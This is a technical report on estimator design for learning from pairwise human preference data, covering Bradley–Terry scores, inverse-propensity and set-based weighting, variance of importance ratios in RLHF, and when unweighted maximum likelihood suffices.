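# Variance and estimator design in learning from pairwise human comparisons with partial feedback

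## What pairwise comparisons show and what they leave out

A pairwise comparison is a judgement about which of two things is better, such as two wines or two essays. For chess players, the result of a game serves as the judgement. Statisticians have been turning such comparisons into rankings and scores for about a century. Much of the recent work concerns language models, the programs behind chatbots. Developers show people two answers to the same question and ask which they prefer. These choices are used to train models, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and to rank models on public leaderboards.

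People judge only a small and uneven sample of the possible pairs. Ignoring the unevenness can bias the estimate, and collecting more data may not remove that bias. Correcting for it usually means giving extra weight to the rare pairs, which increases variance because a handful of comparisons can then swing the result. Much of the research on estimators for this kind of data is about how to trade off bias and variance.

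### One record

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey written for statisticians, use an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's judgements on the answers of many language models. The prompt (the text a user types in) was a question about who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. The person preferred GPT-4's answer. The record contains only the prompt, the two answers and that choice.

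A comparison pair is two answers to the same prompt, shown side by side for a person to judge. X is the prompt and Z is the label, with Z = 1 if the person preferred the first answer and Z = 0 if they preferred the second, as they did here.

*Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard set-up, in which one model writes two answers independently and a person picks between them. The model is called a policy, meaning a rule that assigns a probability to every possible answer to a prompt. The policy that wrote the compared answers is the logging policy, π₀, which many papers call the reference policy. Analysts do not always know π₀. As Xu and colleagues point out, the answers may come from a collection of models, as they do in PRISM.

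People disagree with each other, and one person may choose differently on another day. So it makes sense to treat the label as a weighted coin flip that gives 1 with probability μ, the preference probability, which is the chance that a person prefers the first member of the pair. A single label is weak evidence about μ, because a pair with μ = 0.55 and a pair with μ = 0.95 will both usually produce a 1.

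An ideal answer written by a person would carry much more information than a choice between two answers. Researchers ask for choices mostly because they take less effort. Liu and colleagues note that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

### Two kinds of missing information

People never see most of the possible pairs of answers. *Chatbot Arena* (2024), the paper behind the public leaderboard of that name, describes a platform that picks a pair of models at each step, shows their answers to a user, and observes one response from the user. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues, 2026) analyses a set of conversations from the platform with 20 models and 32,980 prompts. Twenty models make 190 possible pairings for every prompt, so with one comparison per prompt, people saw about half a percent of the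 possible comparisons.

The probability that a pair is shown and labelled is its propensity, q. A platform that picks the pairs at random itself knows q exactly. In other data, nobody designed the selection. *Learning Preference from Observed Rankings* (2026) uses the term "selection in observability" for cases where a comparison enters the data only if a person saw both items, or at least had them available. Popular items then appear often and niche items rarely, and an analyst who ignores this selection can mistake how often an item was available for how much people like it.

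The other gap concerns the pairs people do see. A person who compares two answers gives a choice but no score, so the label doesn't show whether both answers were excellent or both were dreadful. *Linear and Neural Dueling Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (2026) contrasts dueling bandits with standard bandits. In a standard bandit problem, the learner picks one option per round and sees a numerical payoff, whereas in a dueling bandit problem it picks two options and sees only which one won.

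Some platforms also let people declare a tie or say that both answers are bad. Frauen and colleagues give each response category a weight, so that a tie, for instance, counts as half a win for each side. This report assumes the simpler binary label from here on.

Showing the same pair of answers to a thousand people gives a precise estimate of that pair's μ but no information about unseen pairs. It also leaves the absolute quality of the answers unknown, because μ only measures how they compare with each other.

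### The Bradley–Terry model

To get from choices to scores, one needs an assumption about how the two relate. The usual one goes back to Ernst Zermelo in 1929, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalised it in 1952. Each item has a score r, and the chance that the first item wins depends only on the difference between the two scores:

μ = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

The function σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. A gap of 0 gives μ = 0.5, a gap of 1 gives μ ≈ 0.73, and a gap of 3 gives μ ≈ 0.95. Solving for the gap gives the log-odds of winning, ln(μ/(1 − μ)). In RLHF, the score belongs to an answer in the context of its prompt and is called the reward.

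The formula for the probabilities uses only the differences between scores. Adding ten to every score changes none of the probabilities, so comparisons cannot determine the overall level of the scores, no matter how many are collected. Analysts set that level by convention, for instance by making the scores sum to zero.

The model is attractive because it can estimate the outcome for pairs nobody compared. Suppose A beats B with probability 0.7 and B beats C with probability 0.8. The gaps are 0.85 and 1.39, which add up to about 2.23, so A should beat C about 90% of the time, even if nobody compared them directly. This works only if a chain of compared pairs connects the two items. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) explain in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* that a global ranking needs a connected graph of comparisons, where such a chain joins any two items.

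The assumption also limits which preferences the model can represent. Twenty items have 190 separate preference probabilities, but the model describes them with only 19 free parameters. No set of scores can represent preferences that run in a circle, as in rock–paper–scissors. Xu and colleagues think that human preferences over answers probably violate the model, citing a long literature on intransitive and inconsistent choice. How much this matters depends on what one is trying to estimate, and some quantities can be estimated without the model.

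### Four pairs

This invented example illustrates the targets and is small enough to check by hand. In each round, a platform draws one of four comparison pairs at random, with the propensities below, and shows it to one person, who gives one label. The first answer in every pair comes from model A and the second from model B, so the averages compare the two models.

| Pair | Propensity q | Preference probability μ | Log-odds of μ |
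|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.80 | 1.39 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 2.94 |

The lopsided pairs in the table are rare, as they would be on a platform that tends to show people close contests. The analyst knows the q column and wants to learn something about the μ column from labels alone.

### Three different targets

Researchers use the same records to estimate at least three different quantities, so what an analyst wants to learn is less obvious than it seems.

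The simplest target is the average preference over a chosen set of pairs. If all four pairs matter equally, it is (0.5 + 0.7 + 0.8 + 0.95)/4 = 0.7375, so model A wins about 74% of the time. Somebody has to choose the set and the weights, and that choice need not depend on which pairs the platform showed. One example is the Borda score, the average probability that an item beats each of the other items, which Frauen and colleagues include among their ranking scores.

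A developer usually also wants to know how a new model, the target policy π, would have done, but the comparisons on file are between answers that the logging policy wrote. Xu and colleagues define the target policy's total preference as the probability that a person prefers an answer drawn from π to one drawn from π₀ for the same randomly drawn prompt. A policy compared with itself scores 0.5. In one of their experiments, a model wrote film reviews meant to sound positive, and a sentiment classifier judged them in place of people. The true total preference for the trained policy was 0.681. This quantity is hard to estimate because people may never have seen the answers that the target policy is most likely to give.

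Scores can also be expressed on the log-odds scale, as Bradley–Terry rewards are. *Chatbot Arena* uses these as its standard ranking score. In the four-pair example, the corresponding figure is the average log-odds, (0 + 0.85 + 1.39 + 2.94)/4, or about 1.29.

The average log-odds and the average preference are different quantities. The average log-odds is 1.29, while the log-odds of the average preference, 0.7375, is 1.03. Pair 4 contributes about a third of the sum behind the average preference but 57% of the sum behind the average log-odds, because the logistic curve flattens near its ends, where small differences in probability correspond to large differences in score. The choice between the two can also change a ranking. When Frauen and colleagues ranked the 20 models, their Bradley–Terry scores differed more from an earlier published ranking than their Borda scores did, on the same data.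 This doesn't make either set of scores wrong, since the earlier ranking was not a ground truth, but it does mean that "which model is best" can be answered only after choosing a target.

### Overlap and missing at random

Two assumptions stand behind nearly everything that one can do with such data.

Overlap requires every pair that matters for the target to have a propensity above zero. If q is zero for pair 4, the labels carry no information about that pair. The average preference could then be anything from 0.50 to 0.75, depending on the pair's unobserved μ, and the average log-odds could be any number. For a target policy π, Xu and colleagues state overlap as a fixed upper bound on the ratio of an answer's probability under π to its probability under π₀. An answer with positive probability under π and zero probability under π₀ violates this condition.

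Overlap can hold even when some pairs are rarely labeled. Pair 4 satisfies it with q = 0.05, but a hundred rounds will yield only about five labels on that pair. Frauen and colleagues list very small selection probabilities among the practical limitations of their method, because estimates that divide by them become unstable.

Missing at random requires that, given the context, whether a pair gets a label does not depend on what the label would be. Under this condition, the people who answer are a fair sample for that pair, and the share of 1s among its observed labels converges to μ. The condition fails if, for example, half of the people who would have picked the second answer in pair 2 skip the question. The first answer then gets 0.7/(0.7 + 0.15), or 82%, of the observed labels, when the true share is 70%. Knowing how often the platform showed the pair does not correct this bias, because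 it comes from which people respond after seeing the pair.

Under the missing-at-random condition, *Labels or Preferences?* (2026), which studies how to spend a limited annotation budget, lets the choice of what to label depend on any observed feature, including the AI-generated outputs. Fang and colleagues describe a stronger assumption in much of the ranking literature, that the choice of which items to compare is independent of their strengths. The four-pair example violates that assumption because it rarely samples lopsided pairs, but it still satisfies missing at random because the random draw doesn't depend on how any particular person would answer.

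Overlap is the easier of the two assumptions to secure. Frauen and colleagues note that a platform can guarantee it by mixing some random exploration into its choice of pairs. Drawing pairs at random also rules out one way the missing-at-random assumption can fail, but people may still skip questions. If either assumption fails, the data alone may not determine the target, and Frauen and colleagues state that no method can then guarantee an unbiased estimate without further assumptions or information.

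### Why the plain average goes wrong

Suppose both assumptions hold, as they do for the four pairs, and the target is the equal-weight average preference of 0.7375. The obvious estimate is the sum of the labels divided by the number of rounds.

That rule is an estimator, a procedure that turns data into a guess at the target. If the data collection were repeated many times, the guesses would vary. The bias is the average guess minus the truth, and the variance measures how widely the guesses scatter around their average. The mean squared error, the average squared distance from guess to truth, equals the squared bias plus the variance, so accepting a little bias lowers the total error if it removes enough variance. An estimator is consistent if its error shrinks towards zero as the data grow.

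The plain average counts each pair as often as the platform showed it. Its expected value is

0.5 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.15 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.6275,

which is a bias of −0.11. With 100 rounds the guesses scatter with a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of about 0.048, and the typical total error, the root of the mean squared error, is about 0.12. With 10,000 rounds the scatter falls to 0.005 and the total error only to 0.11. More data even makes matters worse in one respect, because a conventional 95% confidence interval at 10,000 rounds runs from roughly 0.618 to 0.637 and shuts out the true value with great assurance.

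The plain average is a good estimator of how often model A wins on the mix of pairs that the platform chose to show, which is enough for anyone who cares about that mix. It is not consistent for the equal-weight average, because half of the labels come from pair 1, where the models are level, and only one in twenty from pair 4, where model A nearly always wins. We can correct this imbalance using the propensities. People see pair 4 a tenth as often as pair 1, so each label on pair 4 should count ten times as much.

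## Inverse-propensity weights for comparison pairs

To correct for this, we divide each label by the propensity of its pair. A label on pair 1 then counts for 1/0.5 = 2 and a label on pair 4 for 1/0.05 = 20, which is the factor of ten we need. Survey statisticians face the same problem when some units are more likely to be sampled than others, and Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson published a general solution in 1952. Wang, Agarwal and Dudík (2017), in *Optimal and Adaptive Off-policy Evaluation in Contextual Bandits*, credit that paper with the estimator that machine-learning researchers now call inverse propensity scoring (IPS).

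### The estimator and why it is unbiased

Write A for the pair that the platform draws in a round, Z for the label, and p(a) for the share that the target gives to pair a. In the four-pair example every p(a) is 1/4. Over n rounds, the estimate is

V̂ = (1/n) Σ [p(A)/q(A)] · Z.

The proof that it is unbiased takes two lines. The expected value of one term is

Σₐ q(a) · [p(a)/q(a)] · μ(a)

= Σₐ p(a) · μ(a),

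and the second line is the target. The first line needs missing at random, which lets us write μ(a) for the average label on pair a, and overlap, which keeps us from dividing by zero. It doesn't need the Bradley–Terry model, as *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) also notes for win rates between policies.

On a live leaderboard, the propensities change as votes come in. The proof still works if we divide each label by the propensity at the time the platform drew that pair, because both lines of the proof hold for every round, conditional on all earlier rounds. *Chatbot Arena* estimates its table of win rates this way, and *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses the same weights for a wider class of targets. Because the rounds are no longer independent, Sargent and colleagues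 need a more general version of the central limit theorem to justify their confidence intervals.

### The variance

An unbiased estimator can still be far off in any one data set. Since Z is 0 or 1, Z² equals Z, and the average square of one term (its second moment) is Σₐ p(a)² μ(a)/q(a). Subtracting the squared mean gives the variance per comparison:

n · Var(V̂) = Σₐ p(a)² μ(a)/q(a) − (Σₐ p(a) μ(a))².

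The propensity sits in the denominator, so a pair with a small q can dominate the sum.

| Pair | Propensity q | Weight p/q | Contribution to the mean | Contribution to the second moment | Share of the second moment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.125 | 0.063 | 4% |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.175 | 0.146 | 8% |
| 3 | 0.15 | 1.67 | 0.200 | 0.333 | 19% |
| 4 | 0.05 | 5.00 | 0.2375 | 1.188 | 69% |
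| Total | 1.00 | | 0.7375 | 1.729 | 100% |

The variance is 1.729 − 0.7375², or about 1.19 per comparison. For the plain average it is 0.23, so the correction makes the variance about five times as large. Pair 4 accounts for 69% of the second moment, although people see it in only 5% of rounds.

With 100 rounds, the weighted estimate has a standard deviation of about 0.109, and the plain average has a total error of 0.12, so the correction helps only slightly at this sample size. With 10,000 rounds, the weighted estimate's standard deviation is about 0.011, and the plain average's total error is about 0.11.

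Wang and colleagues give an error formula that separates the noise in the outcomes from the noise in which options the logging policy happened to pick. For the four pairs, it attributes about 0.20 of the 1.19 variance to people's unpredictable choices and about 0.98 to which pairs were drawn, so more than four-fifths of the variance is unrelated to people disagreeing. In 100 rounds, each win on pair 4 adds 0.05 to the estimate, and two extra draws of that pair can raise the estimate by nearly 0.1. If pair 4 were drawn eleven times and won every time, the estimate would usually exceed 1, which is impossible for a probability.

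Some of this variance is unavoidable in harder problems. Wang and colleagues prove that if prompts hardly ever recur and the analyst has no trustworthy model of the outcomes, no estimator can beat IPS in the worst case by more than a constant factor. The constant in their bound is 1/700, so the result doesn't rule out large improvements over IPS in practice. The theorem also doesn't cover cases like the four pairs, which recur constantly and for which each μ can be estimated from the data.

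### Which probability goes into the denominator

In the four-pair example, q is the probability that the platform draws the pair, because everybody answers. Suppose instead that the platform shows pair 2 with probability 0.30 and only 60% of people respond, for reasons unrelated to their preference. The correct denominator is then 0.18, the probability that a round yields a label on that pair. Rounds without a label still count toward n and add zero to the sum. Dividing by 0.30 would give pair 2 a contribution of 0.105 when it should be 0.175.

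For language models, the logging policy π₀ generates pairs rather than choosing them from a fixed set. It samples two answers to prompt x independently, so the pair (y₁, y₂) has probability π₀(y₁|x) · π₀(y₂|x). The weight is the pair's probability under the chosen target distribution divided by this product.

Take the total preference, which pits an answer from the target policy π against an answer from π₀. The weight is

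π(y₁|x) π₀(y₂|x) / [π₀(y₁|x) π₀(y₂|x)] = π(y₁|x)/π₀(y₁|x) = w(y₁).

The second answer's probability cancels, and only one importance ratio is left. The average of w(y₁)Z is therefore an unbiased estimate. But it was arbitrary to let the first answer stand in for the target policy. Xu and colleagues use each comparison in both orders and average

½ [w(y₁) Z + w(y₂) (1 − Z)].

This expression is half the importance ratio of the winning answer. If π and π₀ are the same policy, all ratios are 1 and every comparison contributes exactly ½, the correct value, so the variance is zero. In the same case, the one-sided version w(y₁)Z has a variance of ¼ per comparison.

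*Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* studies policies that draw N answers and return the one with the highest score, and it lets the analyst choose any opponent. The second ratio cancels, as above, only when the opponent is the policy that wrote the second logged answer.

The weight also contains two ratios when both answers should come from the target policy. In RLHF, developers usually fit a reward model, which predicts an answer's score, to comparisons of an early model's answers. As training continues, the language model's answers look less like the ones people compared, and the reward model becomes inaccurate on them. In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) reweight the old comparisons so that the reward model fits the pairs the current policy would generate. Their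 weight is w(y₁) · w(y₂). The probability of the person's choice is in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels, since retraining the language model doesn't change what people like.

The drawback is that their error bound is proportional to the largest weight, W. If W doubles, it takes four times as many comparisons to keep the bound's sampling term the same. Real errors may be much smaller than the bound. Still, in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) use the same product in direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. They warn that the product can lead to extremely high variance and exploding gradients, so they limit the weights.

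The two answers are independent given the prompt, so the second moment of the pair weight, which is the product of their importance ratios, is the square of the second moment of one ratio. If one ratio has a second moment of 2, the pair weight has a second moment of 4, which is tolerable. For whole answers, however, the second moment of the importance ratio is rarely as low as 2.

### How the weights grow with the length of an answer

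A language model writes an answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the probability of the answer is the product of the token probabilities. The importance ratio is therefore also a product, with one factor per token. In *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) derive the variance of this product when the token ratios are independent. Each token ratio has mean 1 under the logging policy, so if its variance is χ², its second moment is 1 + χ². The second moment of the product is the product of the token ratios' second moments.

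Suppose each token's ratio has a second moment of 1.01. Its standard deviation is then 0.1, so the two policies typically differ by about 10% on any one token. For an answer of 500 tokens we get

1.01⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 145,

and for a pair of such answers, both from the target policy,

1.01¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 21,000.

The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted observations that would give about the same precision. A common rule of thumb estimates it by dividing the number of comparisons by the second moment of the weights. By this rule, 10,000 comparisons have an effective sample size of about 69 if one answer comes from the target policy, and less than 0.5 if both do.

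The average ratio is still 1, but few answers have a ratio near 1. If the logarithm of the ratio is roughly normally distributed, the median ratio in this example is about 0.08. Most answers get very little weight, and a few with huge ratios bring the average up to 1. A sample that misses those few will appear reliable but give an estimate that is far too low.

The independence assumption and the figure of 1.01 are both simplifications. In real text, two policies may agree almost perfectly on most tokens and differ sharply on a few. But Zhang and colleagues also show, without assuming independence, that the ratio varies more for a complete answer than for any opening part of it, as long as the policies differ somewhere in the remainder.

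That result suggests weighting each token in training by only the product of the ratios up to that token. Halfway through the 500-token answer, this shorter product has a variance of about 11, compared with about 144 for the full product. Zhang and colleagues prove that the shorter product introduces no bias if each token's score depends only on the text so far. A human verdict on a finished answer doesn't meet this condition because it also depends on the later tokens. Their own experiments on mathematics problems also use a score for the whole answer, so the proof doesn't strictly cover them. For human comparisons, the shorter product is an approximation that accepts some bias in exchange for much lower variance.

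### Weighting sets instead of lists

Sometimes the order of the two answers carries information about the model that wrote them. *Off-Policy Evaluation from Logged Human Feedback* (Bhargava, Jain and colleagues, 2024) considers a model that has L candidate answers to a prompt and draws an ordered list of K of them without repeats. A person then puts the list in their own order. The value of a policy is the probability that the answer it lists first is also the person's favourite. With K = 2, the list is a comparison pair, and the value is the probability that the first answer wins.

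Let π(a, b) be the probability that the target policy lists a first and b second. Since answers are drawn without repeats, π(a, b) = π(a) · π(b)/(1 − π(a)). The direct Horvitz–Thompson estimator multiplies each success by the ratio for the ordered list, π(a, b)/π₀(a, b). This is unbiased, but it ignores that the person's choice depends on which answers are in the list and not on how the model ordered them. From a comparison logged as (a, b), we therefore also learn what would have happened with (b, a).

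To use this, add up the probabilities of the two orders. The logging policy produces the set {a, b} with probability ν₀ = π₀(a, b) + π₀(b, a). The set contributes

π(a, b) · μ + π(b, a) · (1 − μ)

to the target policy's value, where μ is the chance that a person prefers a to b. So if the person prefers a, the estimate should use π(a, b)/ν₀, and if the person prefers b, it should use π(b, a)/ν₀. On average this gives the contribution above divided by ν₀, and since the set turns up with probability ν₀, the result is unbiased. Bhargava and colleagues call the estimator SetIPS. Bhargava and colleagues presented it at a 2024 workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML, and it appears to be the first statement of weighting over sets for human feedback.

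When the set and the person's favourite are fixed and only the logged order varies, the average of the list-based term over the possible orders is exactly the set-based term. Replacing a random quantity with its average in this way removes the variance due to the order without changing the mean, so the set-based estimate can never have higher variance than the list-based one. Xu and colleagues apply the same step when they use each comparison in both orders, in a setting where the two orders are equally likely.

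The reduction in variance can be large. Suppose there are only two candidates, a and b, and 60% of people prefer a. The logging policy lists a first 90% of the time, and the target policy does so 20% of the time. The target policy's value is 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.44. The list-based weights are 0.22 and 8, and the variance per comparison is about 2.39. The set {a, b} always appears under both policies, so the ratio of set probabilities is 1. The set-based estimate uses 0.2 when a wins and 0.8 when b wins, and its variance per comparison is 0.086, about 28 times smaller.

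The published formula contains an error. Bhargava and colleagues split the set-based term into two factors, the ratio of set probabilities and the probability that the target policy lists the winner first, given the set. They write the second factor as π(a)/(π(a) + π(b)), which is exact only if the list contains all the candidates or the answers in it are equally likely. For two answers with probabilities 0.5 and 0.1 among several candidates, this expression gives 0.83, while the list probabilities give 0.64. Their proof that SetIPS is unbiased treats the expression as equal to the actual conditional probability. Using π(a, b)/ν₀ avoids the problem. If the experiments used the printed formula, the set-based results for short lists contain some bias.

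### The experiments of Bhargava and colleagues

Bhargava and colleagues ran their main experiments in simulation, with seven candidate answers per prompt. They drew random features for prompts and answers and a random true reward. The logging policy was a noisy copy of the true reward, and the five policies to evaluate in each run were noisy copies of the logging policy. The default was two answers per list and apparently 3,000 logged rounds. They compared list-based IPS and SetIPS with a direct method, which fits a preference model and uses no weights, and with doubly robust versions that combine the two approaches. Each result is an average over 50 runs.

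Bhargava and colleagues compared the estimators at different list lengths. With a correct preference model, the doubly robust estimator over sets had the smallest error, followed by the one over lists. List-based IPS was worst when the list held all seven answers. Seven answers can be ordered in 5,040 ways but form only one set, so the set probability is 1 and SetIPS did well. When noise was added to the preference model's features, the direct method fell behind the weighted estimators. With a fixed amount of this noise, SetIPS was second best for lists of more than four answers.

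Another experiment tested the methods on Nectar, a dataset of answers by well-known language models, using 500 prompts with seven answers each. Phi3 was the logging policy, and the evaluated policies were mixtures that moved step by step from Phi3 to Llama3. SetIPS had the smallest error for lists of more than two answers, and list-based IPS had the largest error at every length.

The results are less encouraging for comparison pairs. Seven candidates give 42 ordered pairs and 21 unordered sets, so ignoring order merges only two cases into one. On Nectar, the direct method worked well for pairs. Bhargava and colleagues explain that the preference probabilities were close to 0.5 for most prompts, so a constant guess of 0.5 was nearly right and the weights only added variance. Most of the evidence for weighting over sets therefore comes from longer lists than this kind of data usually contains.

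### What the weights do in training

So far the target policy has stayed fixed. A developer can also search for the policy with the highest estimated value, and then the weights change during the search. Take the simplest objective, the average of w(y)Z, where y is the answer that the policy might have written and Z is 1 if it won. The logging policy is fixed, so the gradient of w is

∇w = ∇π/π₀ = (π/π₀) · (∇π/π) = w ∇log π,

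and each comparison contributes w ∇log π · Z to the gradient of the objective. Bhargava and colleagues use the same gradient with lists in place of single answers. The term ∇log π is the direction that makes the answer more likely, and w sets the size of the step. A step that raises the probability of a preferred answer also raises w, which makes the next step larger.

If the logging policy gives a preferred answer a probability of 0.10, its weight w is 1 at the start of training and 2 once the policy has raised the probability to 0.20. If the probability has instead dropped to 0.01, the weight is only 0.1, although this is when the probability most needs to rise. When there are only a few possible answers, ∇log π limits the step because it shrinks as the probability nears 1. If a single adjustable parameter sets the answer's probability, the step is proportional to w(1 − π), which is 0.9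 at the start, peaks at 2.5 when π = 0.5, and returns to 0.9 when π = 0.9. A long answer has such a small probability that 1 − π stays close to 1 and hardly reduces the step.

The gradient is correct, because an answer that the policy writes more often matters more to the policy's value. But a search over policies will favor answers that won by luck. Suppose a prompt occurs once in the data and the winning answer had a probability of 0.01 under π₀. A policy that puts all its probability on that answer gets a ratio of 100, and by Xu and colleagues' formula this single comparison contributes 50 to the average, although a total preference can't exceed 1. Both Xu and colleagues and Bhargava and colleagues subtract a penalty that grows as π moves away from π₀.

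Bhargava and colleagues used such a penalty to train policies on three simulated problems with 1,000 logged lists each. DPO, which doesn't use these weights, was among the best methods on all three, and the doubly robust version over sets came second. The plots show single training runs, so small differences between methods mean little.

*When Importance Sampling Misallocates Credit* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests the weights more cleanly by switching them off. The experiment used a 4-billion-parameter model and a training method that gives every token of an answer the same score. The scores rated each answer on its own and involved no human comparisons. With the weights on, tokens the model had already made more likely got larger updates, which the paper calls a rich-get-richer effect, while a token whose probability had fallen from 0.9 to 0.1 got a weight of only 1/9. With all weights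 set to 1, the final accuracy was about the same, and the model became repetitive more slowly. But there was little mismatch for the weights to correct, because the answers came from a very recent version of the same model. The average ratio for a whole answer in the weighted run was about 1.0004. The result is therefore weak evidence about old comparisons of another model's answers, where the ratios can run into the hundreds.

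## When reweighting is needed and when it only adds noise

The plain average in the four-pair example was wrong because it averaged over the wrong mix of pairs. But many analysts want to fit a preference model rather than estimate an average over pairs, and a model that is right about every pair is right about any mix of them. For these analysts, there is an old argument that weights only add noise.

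### The argument against weights

Maximum likelihood picks the parameter values that make the observed labels most probable. The case for leaving it unweighted has three premises:

1. The model is correctly specified, meaning that some setting of its parameters gives the true μ for every pair.
2. Whether a label enters the data depends only on the prompt and the pair.
3. The compared pairs are enough to determine the parameters.

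If all three hold, unweighted maximum likelihood is consistent, and in large samples no weighting makes it more precise.

Statisticians call this covariate shift: the inputs (here prompts and pairs) are distributed differently in the data than in the population of interest, but the distribution of outcomes for a given input is the same in both. The classic analysis is Hidetoshi Shimodaira's *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000). Tian (2024), in *Lecture 3*, gives a short proof of consistency. No prediction for a pair has a higher expected log-likelihood than the true μ, so the true parameters maximize the expected log-likelihood for each pair, and therefore also for any weighted average over pairs.

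To see what the weights cost, suppose an automatic grader has scored all the answers in the four-pair example. The score gaps x are 0, 0.85, 1.39 and 2.94, and the log-odds of a preference are θx, with a true θ of 1 that the analyst has to estimate. One label on a pair carries information I = x²μ(1 − μ) about θ. The large-sample variance of the estimate, multiplied by the number of rounds, is

without weights: 1/Σ qI ≈ 8.9

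with weights: Σ (p²/q)I / (Σ pI)² ≈ 14.3.

The weighted fit needs about 60% more comparisons for the same precision. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the second expression is never smaller than the first. Using the model also makes the estimate of the average preference more precise. With 100 rounds, the unweighted fit's estimate has a standard deviation of about 0.04, compared with 0.109 for the inverse-propensity estimate, which uses no model.

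*Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (Ge, Tang and colleagues, 2023) strengthens Shimodaira's result, which compared unweighted maximum likelihood only with weighted versions of it, in the limit of infinite data. The paper proves that for many parametric models and a large enough finite sample, no method can improve on the unweighted fit's worst-case error by more than a constant factor. Its guarantee for the unweighted fit doesn't require bounded importance weights, while its guarantee for the weighted fit does.

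Ge and colleagues also argue that correct specification is becoming more realistic, because large models can approximate almost anything. This argument is weaker for preferences, because a reward model with billions of parameters still gives each answer a single score and so still has the limits of the Bradley–Terry model.

### Three items that no scores fit

Suppose people prefer A to B 90% of the time, B to C 60% of the time, and A to C 60% of the time. These preferences contain no cycle, but they violate the Bradley–Terry model. Under that model, the log-odds for A over B (2.20) and B over C (0.41) add, so people should prefer A to C about 93% of the time.

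If all three pairs appear equally often, A has 1.5 expected wins out of two comparisons, C has 0.8 and B has 0.7. The maximum likelihood scores reproduce these totals. Since every item appears in the same number of comparisons, the ranking follows the totals and places C above B. People prefer B to C when they compare the two directly, but B loses to A so often that its score falls below C's.

If nobody ever compares A with B, the model can fit the other two pairs exactly by scoring A and B both 0.41 above C. B now ranks above C and level with A, even though A would beat B in nine out of ten comparisons.

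| Preference | True probability | Fit with all pairs equally often | Fit without A–B comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 90% | 76% | 50% |
| B over C | 60% | 46% | 60% |
| A over C | 60% | 74% | 60% |

If the other two pairs are equally common, B and C swap ranks when A–B makes up one-fifth of comparisons. So the ranking depends on the sampling plan, however many labels are collected.

Suppose a platform shows the pair A–B in 10% of rounds and each of the other two pairs in 45%. The unweighted fit ranks B above C. With inverse-propensity weights, each A–B label counts 4.5 times as much as any other label, and the fit converges to the ranking from the equal plan, with C above B. The weighted model is still wrong, since it gives C a 54% chance of beating B. But weighting lets the analyst choose which sampling plan the ranking reflects, instead of accepting the platform's plan, which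 may have been chosen for reasons unrelated to the ranking.

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove the general version. Apart from constants, the expected loss of an unweighted Bradley–Terry fit is

Σₐ q(a) · D(μ(a) ‖ μ̂(a)),

where q(a) is pair a's share of the comparisons, μ̂(a) is the model's prediction, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the mismatch between two distributions that is zero only if they agree. If the model can bring every D to zero, the shares don't matter. Otherwise the fit accepts larger errors on the rare pairs.

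A simulation compared two sets of preferences among 16 items. One set followed the Bradley–Terry model, and the other violated it but had the same best-fitting scores. As the number of comparisons rose from 128 to 131,072, the average error in the predicted probabilities fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points for the first set, but only from 10.2 to 6.6 for the second, although the learned scores approached the same target in both cases. The simulation illustrates the error that more data can't remove. It doesn't show how a different sampling plan would change the scores, because the design held the target fixed.

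Pukdee and colleagues show that the Bradley–Terry model holds if, for each prompt, the winning answer comes from one distribution and the losing answer comes independently from another. They see a warning sign in datasets where someone made the preferred answer by editing the rejected one, since the two answers are then dependent. The model may still hold in such datasets, because dependent answers can also produce preferences that fit it.

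The scores may also exist while the logistic curve is wrong. *Semiparametric analysis for paired comparisons with covariates* (2026) compares maximum likelihood with an estimator that doesn't assume this curve. In simulations, maximum likelihood mostly had the smaller bias when the curve was logistic, and the other estimator had the smaller bias when it wasn't. Even with the wrong curve, maximum likelihood still estimated the effects of the covariates (measured features of the items) without bias in these simulations. So a misspecified model can still estimate some quantities well, and a more flexible model is sometimes a better remedy than weights.

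Fitting the model with and without weights is a simple check on the premises. In the grader example with 1,000 rounds, the two estimates of θ should differ by less than about 0.14 in 95% of datasets if the premises hold. A larger difference is evidence that something is wrong, but a smaller one is weaker evidence that the premises hold, because both estimates can share the same bias.

### Pairs that nobody compared

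Weights multiply existing labels, so they can't replace missing comparisons. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (Bong and Rinaldo, 2021) studies unweighted Bradley–Terry fits for any pattern of comparisons, including items that almost always win. No finite estimate exists when an item has won all its comparisons, because raising its score always makes the data more probable. Five labels on pair 4 have a 77% chance of all being wins, and no positive weight can turn one of them into a loss.

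In less extreme cases, the scores are finite but poorly determined. Pukdee and colleagues measure this with a quantity they call connectivity. For any two scoring functions the model could learn, they divide how much the functions differ on the compared pairs by how much they differ on the answers of interest. Connectivity is the smallest such ratio. If it is low, two scoring functions can match on nearly all the training data and still differ on the answers of interest.

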